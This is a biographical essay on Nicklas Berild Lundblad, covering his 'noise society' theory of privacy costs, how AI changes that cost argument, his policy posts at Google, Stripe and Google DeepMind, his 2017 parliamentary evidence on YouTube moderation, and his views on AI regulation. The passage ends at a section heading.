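# Nicklas Berild Lundblad: his career in information law, technology policy and AI

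## His academic work: privacy, law and the cost of information

Nicklas Berild Lundblad is a Swedish lawyer and informatics scholar who has spent most of his career in public policy for technology companies. Informatics is the study of information systems and how people and organisations use them. A company's public policy staff deal with governments, legislators and regulators on its behalf. They follow draft laws, explain to officials how a proposed rule would affect the company's products, argue for changes, and advise executives on what governments are likely to do next. Lundblad did this work at Google and the payments company Stripe, then led it at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The OECD's expert profile from his time at DeepMind, *Nicklas Lundblad*, gives his remit as public policy and public affairs. He has since left, and his publisher's author page, Biteback Publishing's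 *Nicklas Berild Lundblad*, describes the post in the past tense.

Lundblad did his academic research while holding policy jobs. He has a law degree from Stockholm University, a bachelor's degree in philosophy and a doctorate in applied information technology from the University of Gothenburg, according to his profile at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. He joined Google in 2007, according to re:publica's conference biography, *Nicklas Lundblad*, and defended his doctoral thesis, *Law in a Noise Society*, on 20 February 2008. The article that introduced his main academic idea dates from an earlier job. The journalist Declan McCullagh sent an early version to his mailing list in *New paper on collective vs. individual expectation of privacy* (2004), with a note from a friend of Lundblad's who said he worked at the Swedish Chamber of Commerce.

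Much of that research starts from the idea that control requires sacrifices. The idea already appears in *Technotopias* (2000), a book of essays Lundblad wrote for the Swedish think tank Timbro. He argued that the state could stop people from breaking the law over the Internet, just as it could stop crime by post if it opened every letter, but that most citizens would find the sacrifice too great. He proposed judging a channel by the number of illegal acts per megabit exchanged. He admitted that nobody might ever be able to calculate such an index, but he doubted that the Internet would score much worse than the post or the telephone. He also separated four things that a state can try to regulate about a technology: its introduction into society, its possession, its design and its use. He thought use was the hardest to regulate.

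### The argument of "Privacy in the Noise Society"

Four years later, he developed his idea about price into a theory in *Privacy in the Noise Society*, which Lawpub's *Articles by Nicklas Lundblad* dates to September 2004. He challenged a fear, common in books of the time, that automated collection of personal data would let a state control its whole population. He argued that this fear assumes both cost efficiency, meaning the state can afford to collect and structure data on everybody, and data quality, meaning the data are accurate, deep and durable enough to act on. A state without good data might still be a dictatorship, he argued, but a random one. He treated separately the state that collects data mainly to frighten people. Accuracy hardly matters in that case as long as citizens believe in it, but he expected them to find out soon enough that the threats were empty.

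In Lundblad's view, two visions of the future dominated the debate. In one, the control society, technology has almost abolished privacy. Most writers imagined this society as Orwell or Huxley did, but a few, notably David Brin, hoped that full transparency would make everyone accountable. In the other, the privacy society, encryption, law and public awareness keep personal data safe. Lundblad thought both were unrealistic because they would cost too much to sustain.

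He borrowed a distinction from informatics to count the costs. Data are loose facts. They become information when someone relates them to one another, and knowledge when someone interprets the result. In an invasion of privacy, someone likewise collects data about a person, structures them, interprets them and sometimes spreads what was learned. Lundblad thought that only a human being can seriously invade another's privacy, so the invasion is mostly potential until somebody interprets the data. Much of the later argument rests on this view.

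Each step has its own cost. The cost of collection may grow in line with the number of people watched. The cost of structuring probably grows faster, because the watcher also has to map the relations between people. Among 1,000 people there are 499,500 possible pairs, and among a million there are about 500 billion. Interpretation takes trained staff, whose wages technology does not easily reduce. Storage adds more, since old formats decay, and a surveillance state that had started in the early 1970s would have been struggling with its own archives by 2004. He also argued that there is an indirect cost, because inventors and entrepreneurs profit from knowing things that others do not yet know. Under total transparency they would lose their reason to try, and the economy would stagnate. He concluded that there is a "privacy border", a number of people beyond which the costs of control rise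 so steeply that the watcher can take on no more.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that it costs 1 krona to collect the data on one person and 10 kronor to structure them. An officer then needs 20 hours, at 500 kronor an hour, to read the file and decide what it means.

| Step | One person (kronor) | One million people (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | 1 | 1 million |
| Structuring | 10 | 10 million |
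| Interpreting | 10,000 | 10,000 million |
| Total | 10,011 | 10,011 million |

A jealous neighbour could raise the first total. The second would need 12,500 officers working 1,600 hours each for a year, and by the end the early files would be out of date. Making collection free would save a hundredth of one per cent. (The example is kind to the state, since it lets structuring costs rise only in line with the population.)

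The privacy society also costs money. Companies pay to interpret vaguely worded data protection law and adapt their systems to it, and somebody has to pay for the protective technology. Following the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, Lundblad also pointed out that people use privacy to hide unflattering facts, so strong protection might lead to more fraud and crime. It might also hamper the press, though he conceded that this is hard to prove. He discussed the privacy society only briefly and gave no figures for either kind of society.

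Lundblad called the result the noise society, in which anyone's life can be charted, but not everyone's. In his terms, the collective expectation of privacy is high because most people go unwatched, while the individual expectation is low because a person whom somebody decides to investigate has little protection. He took the term "noise" from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, where it means whatever distorts a message on its way to the receiver. Lundblad treated the snooper as the receiver. There may be too much data for the snooper to collect, the data may conflict when he tries to structure them, or he may be too overloaded to interpret the result.

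### What he drew from it for technology and law

Lundblad reasoned that protection comes from going unnoticed, so he advised against encryption, which at the time made its users look as if they had something to hide. He preferred steganography, which hides a message inside an innocent-looking one, and gave the example of a website that disguised secret messages as spam. He made an exception for settings where encryption is normal, such as online shopping. Most web traffic is now encrypted, so that exception covers most cases. He also suggested answering a census with small errors, such as giving a wife's name as Anna instead of Emma, because refusing to answer would attract attention.

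He wanted designers of privacy-enhancing technologies, which limit what others can learn about a person from data, to apply the same principle. He called such tools Jante-technologies, after the rule in Aksel Sandemose's fiction that you should not believe you are somebody. One would keep the number and size of a user's e-mails close to the statistical average. Another would generate thousands of slightly altered copies of a web page, so that a search engine could not tell which was the original. This would also make the search engine worse for everyone else, which he did not take into account.

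The noise society's great weakness is that it does not protect a person whom someone is determined to find, and the law has to deal with that. Lundblad's example was Amy Boyer, an American whose stalker bought her personal data from an online agency called Docusearch and killed her in 1999. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held in 2003 that an investigator must take reasonable care before disclosing a person's data to a client. Lundblad saw the ruling as a way to revive a Swedish proposal for an "abuse model" of data protection, under which the law would punish harmful uses of data and leave ordinary handling alone. The proposal had stalled because nobody could define abuse. Requiring the sender to find out, as far as possible, what the recipient intends would at least be a start.

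He then assessed the eight privacy principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose guidelines shaped European law. He thought that limits on data collection, its purposes and further use matter less in a noise society. The duty to keep data accurate matters more, because checking everything would make mass collection ruinously expensive. He thought openness about who holds data would support a duty of care, accountability was sound in any society, and the security principle would change little. More surprisingly, he judged the right to see and correct one's own file harmful, since anyone who uses it stands out. This follows only if people have to ask for their files, because a rule requiring companies to send everyone their file once a year would single nobody out.

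### His replies to critics, and the effect of AI

Lundblad listed five objections himself. One was that he had no evidence that control societies are unstable. He answered that none had appeared despite decades of rapid technical change, and that those who disagreed should offer another explanation. Constitutions, courts, elections and public anger would explain the absence just as well. Another critic might say that nobody expected a perfect Orwellian state, and that the real trouble is the slow erosion of privacy by businesses, the "little brothers". He granted the point, and claimed only that the critic would do better to understand the economics first. To the objection that a noise society might be a horrible place to live, he replied that it might be, but he was describing such a society, not recommending it. Andrew Odlyzko's work on price discrimination suggested a harder problem, that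 the profit from charging each customer a different price could exceed the cost of filtering the noise. Lundblad accepted that companies might do this, but maintained that invading privacy costs more in a noise society, and that nobody could build a dictatorship on it.

The remaining objection is that technology will make the costs disappear. Lundblad agreed that it would cut the cost of collecting and spreading data, and perhaps of structuring them. He thought interpretation was different, because people have limited time to read and computers had done little to increase it. He allowed one exception, which was that control might become "highly automated and mechanised". He called this the "big box" society, where computers control humans, as distinct from the big brother society, where humans use computers to control other humans. It would need advances in artificial intelligence that had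 not yet been made in 2004.

A language model can now read a person's messages, purchases and movements and write a judgement of what that person is like, for a tiny fraction of an officer's wage. *AI Further Erodes Privacy* (2025), a note from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, describes companies that already use AI to make sense of the data they collect and to draw inferences. The note does not give a price for this, so the figures here again come from the invented example. If a model reads each of a million files for 5 kronor and passes the most suspicious one per cent to officers, the reading costs 5 million kronor and the officers' work on 10,000 people costs 100 million. Collection and structuring bring the total to 116 million kronor, little more than one per cent of the old figure, and the work takes 125 officers instead of 12,500.

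So charting everyone is affordable, at least as far as reading costs are concerned. The cost of mapping relations does not prevent it either, because most of those 500 billion pairs never have anything to do with each other and a computer need only store the ones that do. Lundblad holds that only humans invade privacy. In the example no human reads the files of 990,000 people, so by his definition their privacy is nearly intact, but this will not reassure them much if the model's verdict decides who gets a loan or a visa.

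The assumption about data quality holds up better. If only 100 people in the million are real targets, then at least 9,900 of the 10,000 flagged are innocent. In 2004 this kind of noise was supposed to exhaust the watcher. When interpreting data takes little effort, the watcher can tolerate the errors, and the people wrongly flagged suffer the consequences. AI also makes convincing noise easier to produce, so some form of Jante-technology may still work, though the outcome is unclear.

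His legal advice divides in the same way. Blending in with the crowd is poor protection against a machine that examines everyone in it. For the big box society, however, Lundblad had prescribed rules on how to build the systems and limits on how far computers may decide by themselves on the basis of personal information. In the terms of his 2000 book, this is regulation of design. It was a side remark in 2004, but it is now probably the most useful passage in the article.

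He has since revised the premise. In an article for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, he takes up the economists' argument that AI makes prediction better and cheaper, which could threaten people's autonomy by making them easier to manipulate. His recommendation has barely changed. He argues that the law should prevent demonstrable harm and stop treating data collection as suspect, and that the European principles of collecting as little as possible, and only for a purpose fixed beforehand, hinder discovery. But his reasons have nearly reversed. In 2004 he argued that collection mattered little because hardly anyone could afford to interpret the results. Now he argues that society should permit it because AI can interpret them and may find knowledge that improves people's health, for instance in genetic data.

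Once reading takes little effort, a limit on collection is one of the few ways the law can act before the damage is done, though the benefits he describes may well be real. Without that limit, regulators would have to define manipulation and catch it afterwards. Lundblad himself had reported that the Swedish abuse model stalled on a similar definition.

### The thesis and the university posts

Lundblad ended the 2004 article by asking how the law should balance free speech, copyright and privacy in a noise society. The title of his 2008 doctoral thesis uses the concept again and broadens the subject from privacy to law. He submitted the thesis in Gothenburg's Department of Applied Information Technology rather than in a law faculty, which suits an argument that draws as much on informatics as on legal doctrine. He returned to the phrase "noise society" in June 2025, in an essay on AI and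 culture for his newsletter, *Unpredictable Patterns*.

He held two university posts while working at Google. He was a non-residential fellow at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, where his fields were copyright and privacy. The center's profile of him dates from his time running a policy team at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, which ended in 2013. KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, appointed him adjunct professor from 1 November 2014. Adjunct professors at KTH work there part-time and have their main job outside the university. His post was in the Department of Industrial Economics and Management, and its subject was innovation in technology-driven service industries, according to KTH's *Nicklas Lundblad from Google, new adjunct professor at INDEK* (2014). He still held it in 2017, according to re:publica. Neither KTH nor Stanford lists any courses or publications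 from these posts or says when they ended.

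## The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce, Google and Stripe

Most of the evidence about Lundblad's jobs comes from short biographies on the websites of conferences and institutes. Speakers usually supply these biographies themselves, and he seems to have done so. The Aspen Institute Central Europe and re:publica use the same sentence about an award he won in 2012. The biography in *Thursday tea time talk*, an announcement from the European innovation network EIT ICT Labs, switches to the first person halfway through. These biographies are good evidence of his job titles, since a false title would be easy to expose, but weak evidence of how well he did the work.

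re:publica's 2017 biography of Lundblad gives the fullest account of the order of his jobs, though it omits one. According to the biography, he joined Google in 2007 and built its public policy team for the Nordic countries. Google then recruited him to build a team for long-term policy research and strategy in Mountain View, California, which he led for three and a half years. In 2013 he returned to Sweden to head the company's European policy team.

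### Two periods at the Chamber

Lundblad also worked at the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce, which represents local businesses, but two biographies from 2023 disagree about when. The OECD puts the job before his time at Google, while Impact CEE, a conference organiser, says he was the Chamber's vice president in 2009, two years after he joined Google.

Two documents from 2009 indicate that he was then at the Chamber, not Google. After hearing him give a keynote at a conference in Uppsala, Florian Michahelles described him in a blog post of 4 September, *Interact 2009, Uppsala* (2009), as a former European policy manager at Google who was now the Chamber's deputy CEO. On 10 November he spoke at a conference on European digital policy in Visby. The programme, the Swedish Presidency's *Visby Agenda* (2009), lists him under the Chamber and Simon Hampton under Google.

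| Account | The Chamber | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Michahelles, September 2009 | Deputy CEO | Former European policy manager |
| Swedish Presidency, November 2009 | Senior Executive Vice President | Simon Hampton speaks for the company |
| re:publica, 2017 | No mention | From 2007, with no break |
| OECD, 2023 | Before Google | 13 years |
| Impact CEE, 2023 | Vice President in 2009 | Various posts, no dates |

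The three titles at the Chamber probably all translate the Swedish *vice vd*, or deputy managing director. The simplest explanation for the dates is that he worked there twice. A friend's note on McCullagh's mailing list places him at the "Swedish Chamber of Commerce" in March 2004, presumably meaning the Stockholm one. He went to Google in 2007, was back at the Chamber by September 2009, and later returned to Google.

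The dates of Lundblad's time in California are consistent with this. He spent three and a half years there, ending in 2013, so he must have arrived between mid-2009 and mid-2010. He was still at the Chamber in November 2009, so he would have moved to Mountain View between then and mid-2010 and returned in May 2013 at the earliest. Google also hired David Mothander in 2010, and he went on to lead its government relations in the Nordic countries, according to the Estonian Institute of Human Rights' *David Mothander*. His hiring is consistent with a vacancy in Lundblad's old post, though Google may just have been expanding the team. The month Lundblad first left Google remains unclear.

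While at the Chamber, Lundblad developed the ideas in his 2004 article further in his Uppsala keynote. He told the audience that companies had people in charge of security but usually nobody in charge of privacy, and that most privacy-enhancing technology was a clumsy addition that made products harder to use. He proposed technology that would help people lie. A social network, for instance, might let users appear willing to accept a contact without disclosing their information to that person. This applies the same idea as the census answer with small errors to a product. Lundblad acknowledged that widespread lying could dissolve trust online, but said that white lies are different and asked whether people might have a right to lie. Michahelles thought the proposals were not meant for direct use, but found that they started a good discussion.

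### His posts at Google

In the year Lundblad joined, Google was already in a public dispute with the Swedish government over a bill that would let the National Defence Radio Establishment, a Swedish intelligence agency, monitor e-mail and telephone traffic crossing the country's borders. In The Local's *Google likens Sweden to dictatorship* (2007), the company's global privacy counsel, Peter Fleischer, threatened never to place servers in Sweden if the bill passed. Nothing connects Lundblad with that threat, but disputes like this are a large part of a national or regional policy team's work.

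After returning to Sweden, he was promoted several times. He was Director of Public Policy in December 2014, according to KTH, and Senior Director for Europe by the following March, when he gave the talk for EIT ICT Labs. By the end of 2017 he was Vice President for Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA). According to the OECD's biography, he held that rank for more than five years. If he was promoted to it after March 2015, he cannot have left before spring 2020, which is consistent with 13 years counted from 2007. Impact CEE also lists him as Head of Global Policy Planning, but does not specify whether he held that post alongside the vice-presidency or after it.

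In the EIT ICT Labs text, Lundblad described his European job as working on "all the opportunities we see", engaging with allies and building up advocacy, but did not mention opponents. A hearing in London two years later better illustrates the difficult part of the work.

### His evidence to the House of Commons

On 19 December 2017 Lundblad appeared for Google before the Home Affairs Committee of the UK House of Commons, which was investigating hate crime. Simon Milner of Facebook and Sinead McSweeney of Twitter appeared with him. Another Google vice president, Peter Barron, had represented the company at the committee's hearing in March. The committee had published an interim report in May, and its members now wanted to know what had changed.

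According to the transcript, the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017), Lundblad began by saying that Google had had 4,500 people working on harmful content that summer and would have 10,000 by the end of 2018. He said its machine learning systems were doing the work of roughly 180,000 people on 40-hour weeks. He also explained that when staff identify a new kind of harmful material, they search for examples, up to 2 million of them for violent extremism. They use the examples to train a system that finds more, and a person makes the final judgement. The chair, Yvette Cooper, welcomed this because in March YouTube, which Google owns, had given a very different answer about whether it searched for such material at all.

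The figure of 180,000, if it is even roughly right, counts against his 2004 claim that technology would hardly reduce the cost of interpretation. It would mean that by 2017 Google, his employer, had automated a great deal of interpretation, at least for the narrow question of whether a video or comment breaks a rule. He did not explain how Google had calculated the figure.

Cooper then raised a propaganda video by National Action, a banned far-right group, which she had reported in the spring. YouTube removed it, but she kept finding it on other channels for about eight months, even after complaining to YouTube's chief executive. Lundblad called this disappointing and explained that people alter such videos to escape detection. He said Google had by then removed 135 of them, some within a few hours and with no more than five views. Cooper asked why YouTube had been so slow to apply technology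 it had long used to catch pirated music. Lundblad credited the committee's "harsh and rightful criticism" with a "sea change" that year but did not explain the delay.

Cooper also complained that, because she had searched for the video, YouTube was now recommending others about "white genocide", as well as a far-right channel called Red Ice TV. Lundblad described a new policy for videos that are objectionable but do not break the rules. Such a video stays up behind a warning page, without comments, and YouTube stops recommending it. Cooper replied that YouTube had not applied this policy to Red Ice TV and was actively promoting the channel to her. Lundblad promised to have reviewers look at it, and admitted that six months into the work Google was "not quite there yet".

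She then suggested that the companies' algorithms were themselves grooming and radicalising people. Milner disagreed, but Lundblad conceded that there was a "funnel of vulnerability" in which recommendations expose vulnerable people to such content. His remedy was Redirect, a programme launched in the UK the day before, which used advertising technology to show counter-arguments to people searching for extremist material. Redirect could help people who search, but those who only follow recommendations would need the other policy.

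Naz Shah asked why inappropriate videos appeared beside children's videos. Lundblad first talked about a related problem, people leaving sexual comments under innocent footage of children. He told her that in the previous month Google had taken down 150,000 videos and removed the comments from 625,000. Shah repeated her question, and when she asked whether the algorithms had been wrong, he answered "Yes".

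Lundblad said Google removed half of terrorist material within two hours and 70 per cent within eight, but he could not tell Sarah Jones when it would reach its two-hour goal. Milner said Facebook removed 83 per cent within one hour. The comparison may be unfair to Google, since Lundblad's figures left out material that its systems caught during upload. He did not know how much revenue YouTube had lost when advertisers withdrew over extremist videos, and he gave no figure for the cost of a reviewer.

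Jones asked whether Ofcom, the British communications regulator, should have more control over the companies. Lundblad answered that Google was already heavily regulated, with ten pieces of legislation in the UK alone, but that it would consider coming under the EU's audiovisual rules for programmes YouTube produced itself. He said these were a very small set of channels, so the concession would have left nearly everything the committee was complaining about outside the rules.

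He also opposed making users prove their identity before posting. Survivors of domestic abuse, he argued, use YouTube to share experiences that they would not discuss under their own names. Tim Loughton objected that YouTube never checks whether people who claim to need anonymity are telling the truth. Lundblad replied that Google removes abuse regardless of who posts it, but Loughton was worried that the person who posted it could return five minutes later under a new name. Lundblad told him that Google had technology to counter this and offered a private briefing, because describing it in public would help people evade it. That risk may well have been real, but without details the committee could not test his claim about the technology.

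Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MPs slate Google, Facebook and Twitter on hate speech* (2017) described the committee as unimpressed by all three companies. Loughton had called their answers "sophistry", and Shah asked Lundblad how ineffective the algorithms must be if they could not protect children. Lundblad thought Google was "getting it right, to be honest". When Rehman Chishti objected that Lundblad's use of "caliphate" for the Islamic State group's territory lent the group legitimacy, Lundblad apologised without reservation.

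At an emergency session the following March, YouTube's counterterrorism lead, William McCants, answered questions for Google instead, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). The committee also published a letter from Lundblad on YouTube's content moderation, listed in the UK Parliament's *Hate crime and its violent consequences inquiry*. In November 2018 the committee's chair was still writing to Twitter and Facebook about a National Action video, according to the same list.

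Lundblad was answering for systems that engineers built and decisions that reviewers made, and he referred several individual cases back to the reviewers. He knew the policies well and admitted faults more readily than Milner did. A public hearing cannot show how hard he pressed for changes inside the company, where a policy head would have most influence over such problems.

### Stripe

He then became global head of technology policy at the payments company Stripe, according to the OECD and Impact CEE, neither of which gives dates. Thirteen years from 2007 would put his departure from Google in 2020, or about a year later if that total excludes his time at the Chamber. He was at DeepMind by 2023, so he spent at most about three years at Stripe.

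Little is on record about what he did or argued at Stripe. The company's advertisement for another post, *UK Public Policy & Government Relations Lead*, describes its policy work as a mixture of financial services, technology and economic policy, aimed at increasing "the GDP of the internet". LobbyFacts, a website that publishes data from the EU's lobbying register, lists the European laws that Stripe tries to influence. Many concern payments and money laundering, but others cover data protection, online platforms and AI. As head of technology policy, he probably worked on the second group, though this is a guess from his title. Some entries on the list date from after he left.

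### Public advice and honours

Lundblad advised the Swedish government for many years and the European Commission through its e-Europe Advisory Group, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. The eEurope programme, which promoted Internet use, ended in 2005, so he probably advised the Commission before he joined Google. According to the OECD, he also founded and ran a small company in publishing and policy research before joining DeepMind.

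In 2006 he was an Eisenhower Fellow, on an American programme that arranges study trips for mid-career professionals. He joined the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA) before or during his years in Mountain View. The academy has about 1,300 elected members, according to the Lund University School of Economics and Management's *Tommy Andersson, new member of the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences*. Impact CEE also lists him as a fellow of the Royal Society of Arts in Britain. His biographies repeatedly mention the Great Manager Award, which Google gave to him and 20 of its other executives worldwide in 2012. These texts contain no other assessment of his management by someone else.

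## Leading public policy at Google DeepMind

Lundblad joined DeepMind, the London-based company that Google bought in 2014, from Stripe. His exact starting date is unknown, but it was no earlier than 2020. He was leading DeepMind's public policy work by 2023, when two conferences listed him as a speaker in that role.

The OECD's conference biography lists him as Head of Global Policy and Public Affairs at DeepMind, while the Impact CEE conference listed him as Director of Public Policy at Google DeepMind. He may have changed posts, but more likely "head" described his role and "director" was his grade. His biographies often use titles loosely. Biteback Publishing, for instance, calls him Stripe's vice president of public policy, a title that the older biographies do not use.

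His job was to set the laboratory's policy strategy and present it to people outside. The OECD's expert profile describes the aim as building a "mandate for solving intelligence" to accelerate science and benefit humanity. Google DeepMind also describes itself as committed to "solving intelligence". Partnership on AI's *DeepMind* explains the goal as programs that can learn to solve any complex problem without being taught how. A mandate is permission to act on other people's behalf, so Lundblad's task was to persuade governments and the public to accept, and preferably support, the attempt to build such programs.

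No election or law gives a company a mandate of this kind, so "mandate" can only mean broad consent. According to the profile, he was to build it with people who had different interests, which suggests they might influence the terms. But the company had already chosen the goal, so someone who thought nobody should build such programs would have had little to contribute.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis. Impact CEE's biography of Lundblad uses the new name and repeats the phrase about a mandate almost word for word. No source reports a change in his remit, but the merger probably broadened his job, since he now spoke for both groups' research.

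### The interview with Hannah Fry

Lundblad set out his views as the company's representative most fully in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry for its podcast. The video, Google DeepMind's *The Balancing Act*, appeared on 4 December 2024, and the audio version, Metacast's *The Balancing Act* (2024), appeared the next day. Lundblad was speaking for an employer that had an interest in the outcome and had commissioned the programme, but Fry still asked some hard questions. The data scientist Hari Thapliyal lists 22 of them on his blog, in dasarpai's *The Balancing Act*, and paraphrases Lundblad's positions.

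Lundblad agreed that AI needs regulation, but he used the word broadly. He followed the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whose book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* describes four forces that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture (the way engineers build a system). For example, a law could require labels on AI-generated pictures, newspapers could treat unlabelled ones as bad practice, customers could avoid products that make them, and engineers could build a hidden watermark into every picture. On this definition, a company's design decision counts as regulation, so someone can agree that AI needs regulation without committing to new legislation.

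He wanted rules to target harm and, as far as possible, not the technology itself. Fry pointed out that governments regulate some technologies directly, such as plutonium and the gene-editing method CRISPR. According to dasarpai's summary, many regulatory decisions respond to potential harm without imposing a blanket ban. This does not fully answer her point, because states restrict who may possess plutonium at all. Waiting to see what the owner does with it could be too late. Lundblad's list in *Technotopias* had included possession.

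Fry then asked whether regulating harms requires knowing in advance what they will be. The Swedish abuse model had stalled on a similar difficulty. Lundblad proposed that governments and companies build institutions to test AI models systematically, using benchmarks (standard tests) to make the results comparable, and develop the rules step by step as they learn more. This is what adaptable, evidence-based regulation means in practice. It solves part of the Swedish problem, since a test can measure how well a model persuades people, but somebody still has to decide when persuasion becomes abuse.

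Even a familiar harm can be hard to write a rule for, and Fry pressed him for an example involving safety thresholds and false positives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system screens 1,000 people, 10 of whom have cancer. On a sensitive setting, it finds 9 of the cancers and wrongly flags 100 healthy people. On a less sensitive setting, it finds 6 and wrongly flags 20. If a rule allowed at most 50 false alarms, the hospital would have to use the less sensitive setting and would miss three more cancers.

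Because of trade-offs like this, Lundblad wanted regulators to weigh a technology's benefits as well as its risks. Fry asked whether it might be better not to go ahead at all if the uncertainty is unavoidable. Lundblad argued that refusing also has drawbacks, particularly in healthcare and in dealing with climate change. This argument works well for cancer screening, where the patients who bear the risk also stand to gain, but less well for general-purpose models, which can harm people who never chose to use them.

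### What he said about existing rules

Lundblad described the national approaches as experiments that everyone would learn from. The EU's AI Act applies across the whole economy and sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. The United States mostly regulates by sector, such as healthcare or education, and relies heavily on industry. China focuses on the algorithms that distribute information and their effect on society. The UK had not yet chosen an approach, though dasarpai's summary suggests it would end up closer to the American one.

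Europe also tends to start from the precautionary principle, under which a developer has to minimise possible harm before deploying a system. The United States tends to start from a cost-benefit principle, under which a risk is acceptable if the benefits are large enough. Lundblad insists on counting rewards, which puts him nearer to the American side.

But he also argued that a clear regulatory framework can encourage innovation, because it gives companies certainty and a goal to work towards. Emissions standards, for example, had spurred the development of electric cars. Fry asked whether the EU's law might similarly spread ideas like SynthID, Google DeepMind's tool for watermarking AI-generated content. The company could therefore profit from this kind of regulation.

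Comparing national experiments requires a way to tell which ones worked. Lundblad suggested judging regulation partly by how quickly AI spreads through society and the economy, since people benefit only once they can use it. This is a reasonable measure of benefit but a poor measure of safety, because it counts every delay against the regulation, even when a regulator has good reason to hold a product back. Companies selling AI also want fast adoption.

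The experiments also affect one another. A company may release a model in a country with weak rules, and people elsewhere may suffer the consequences. International agreement would be the obvious remedy. Lundblad saw value in the work of the UN and the OECD but expected geopolitical tension and competition between countries to limit what they could achieve.

### The objection to waiting

The longest part of the conversation, nearly eight minutes, was about frontier models, the most capable general AI systems. Hassabis had suggested regulating them in a couple of years, and Fry asked, "Why not now?"

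Her question is serious because flexible rules depend on evidence, and some of it arrives only after people have started using a model. If the harm is severe and irreversible, revising the rule afterwards does not help the people already hurt. dasarpai defines frontier models as those more capable than the most advanced existing ones. By that definition, regulators will always have to judge the next model from experience with weaker ones. Until they act, companies decide for themselves what is safe enough.

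Lundblad replied that strict rules introduced immediately might stifle innovation, and that it would be better to build ways of evaluating the models first and develop standards gradually. He had a point, because a law against dangerous models is hard to enforce if nobody knows how to test for danger. But his argument against premature restrictions does not rule out a law that makes testing compulsory straight away, gives a regulator the power to stop a release, and allows the thresholds to be adjusted later. Such a law would bind companies while the standards developed.

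The same difficulty affects his view of self-regulation, which he thought could work if it came with transparency, external audits and government oversight. With those conditions it is hardly self-regulation, and its success depends heavily on whether the auditors can make a company change anything. Fry also asked which applications Google DeepMind considered off limits. The company chooses projects using its own AI principles, which it can rewrite. The interview touched on proposals to ban some uses by law, such as real-time biometric surveillance and social credit systems, in which a state scores its citizens' behaviour.

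### Speaking for an interested company

Fry asked whether people could trust companies to help shape regulation for the public good when they might be seeking a competitive advantage. Lundblad thought companies contribute an understanding of the technology that policymakers lack, while policymakers contribute democratic values and a sense of society's priorities. He thought democracies were better than authoritarian states at combining the two, and he considered it essential for the public sector to build its own expertise.

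This last condition matters most because officials who depend on a company for their understanding of AI can hardly tell when it has left something out, and a policy team can influence a rule a good deal by choosing what to explain. Fry also raised the risk that a few companies would control AI. The remedy proposed in the interview was more public funding for research, which might produce more experts independent of the industry but would not by itself change who owns the largest models.

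Lundblad's positions suited Google, but that does not make them wrong or insincere. The central one goes back at least to his 2004 article, though he already had ties to business through the Chamber of Commerce.

He also took part in policy discussions at the OECD as a member of the Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability and the Expert Group on AI Futures. The OECD lists him as a representative of business, which at least discloses his interest. It gives no dates for his membership, so it is unclear which of the groups' publications appeared while he was a member. His profile does not credit him with contributing to any of them.

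### When he left

Lundblad left Google DeepMind between December 2024 and March 2026. The company still called him its Director of Public Policy when it published the Fry interview on 4 December 2024. By 16 March 2026, Biteback had written on its author page that he "has served" as the laboratory's head of global policy. No dated statement by Lundblad narrows this range.

On 15 May 2025, Lundblad posted to his newsletter a talk he had given at the TUM Think Tank in Munich about his "forth-coming project ideas". He may already have been planning what to do after DeepMind, but the talk is only weak evidence of this, because people with full-time jobs also have project ideas. None of the headlines on his posts from then until mid-July announces a departure.

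Several biographies are out of date and do not establish when Lundblad left DeepMind. CEPA, where he is a senior fellow, still placed him at "now DeepMind" in June 2026, when he had certainly gone. The OECD's profile still listed the DeepMind post in February 2026, but it may have been out of date too, so it does not show that he left only in the last few weeks before Biteback's page.

The CEPA biography calls him a "writer, researcher, and public policy expert" with 20 years' experience at companies like Google, Stripe "and now DeepMind". *Anticipatory Learning and AI*, an announcement Quercia circulated in April 2026 for a talk in Bell Labs' responsible AI series, has almost the same sentence, but it drops "now" and describes him as "independent". Somebody had evidently revised the old text to reflect his departure.

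By June 2026 Owen Larter was Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs at Google DeepMind, according to an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Larter, 2026). In July Lawfare's *Owen Larter* gave his title as head of policy and public affairs, which is close to Lundblad's. Larter previously spent 11 years at Microsoft and now leads the laboratory's policy work worldwide, according to The Ditchley Foundation's *Mr Owen Larter*. His team also runs partnerships that help governments adopt AI in public services.

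None of these sources describes him as Lundblad's successor, and somebody else may have held the post between them. Jennifer Bernal, who had earlier managed Google's policy on media and intellectual property in EMEA, was DeepMind's acting head of policy and partnerships, according to the OECD's page *Jennifer Bernal*. The page is undated, so she may have filled a gap before Lundblad arrived or after he left.

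## His essays, books and talks

Lundblad has written about technology in his own name for most of his career. Since about 2020 he has written mainly in a free newsletter, *Unpredictable Patterns*, which he describes as "learning about things, in an unstructured way". By June 2026 he had published 178 issues, roughly one every twelve days. He published weekly from May to July 2025, but the numbered essays came out about once a month in the spring of 2026. He wrote part of the newsletter while he was a policy executive at Stripe and DeepMind, so his employer had an interest in anything he wrote about technology law at the time.

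Between mid-May and mid-July 2025, Lundblad wrote about privacy, filing, national security and the constraints on AI development, and, with Yannis Mastrogeorgiou, about whether machines can wonder. He also posted a talk in Swedish on national sovereignty and AI from Almedalen, Sweden's annual political week, and a side project, a program for searching the interests and connections of people in the UK Parliament. His 2004 article had treated mapping connections between people as one of the great expenses of surveillance, and the program does a small version of that mapping.

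The posts from those weeks drew at most six likes and two comments each, so few readers have publicly tested his arguments there. He does invite criticism. In his introduction to *After agents: a-cognitive problem solving*, an essay from early 2026 on common assumptions about AI, he promised sweeping generalisations that would be "as easy as possible to attack".

### Liability, orchestration and authorship

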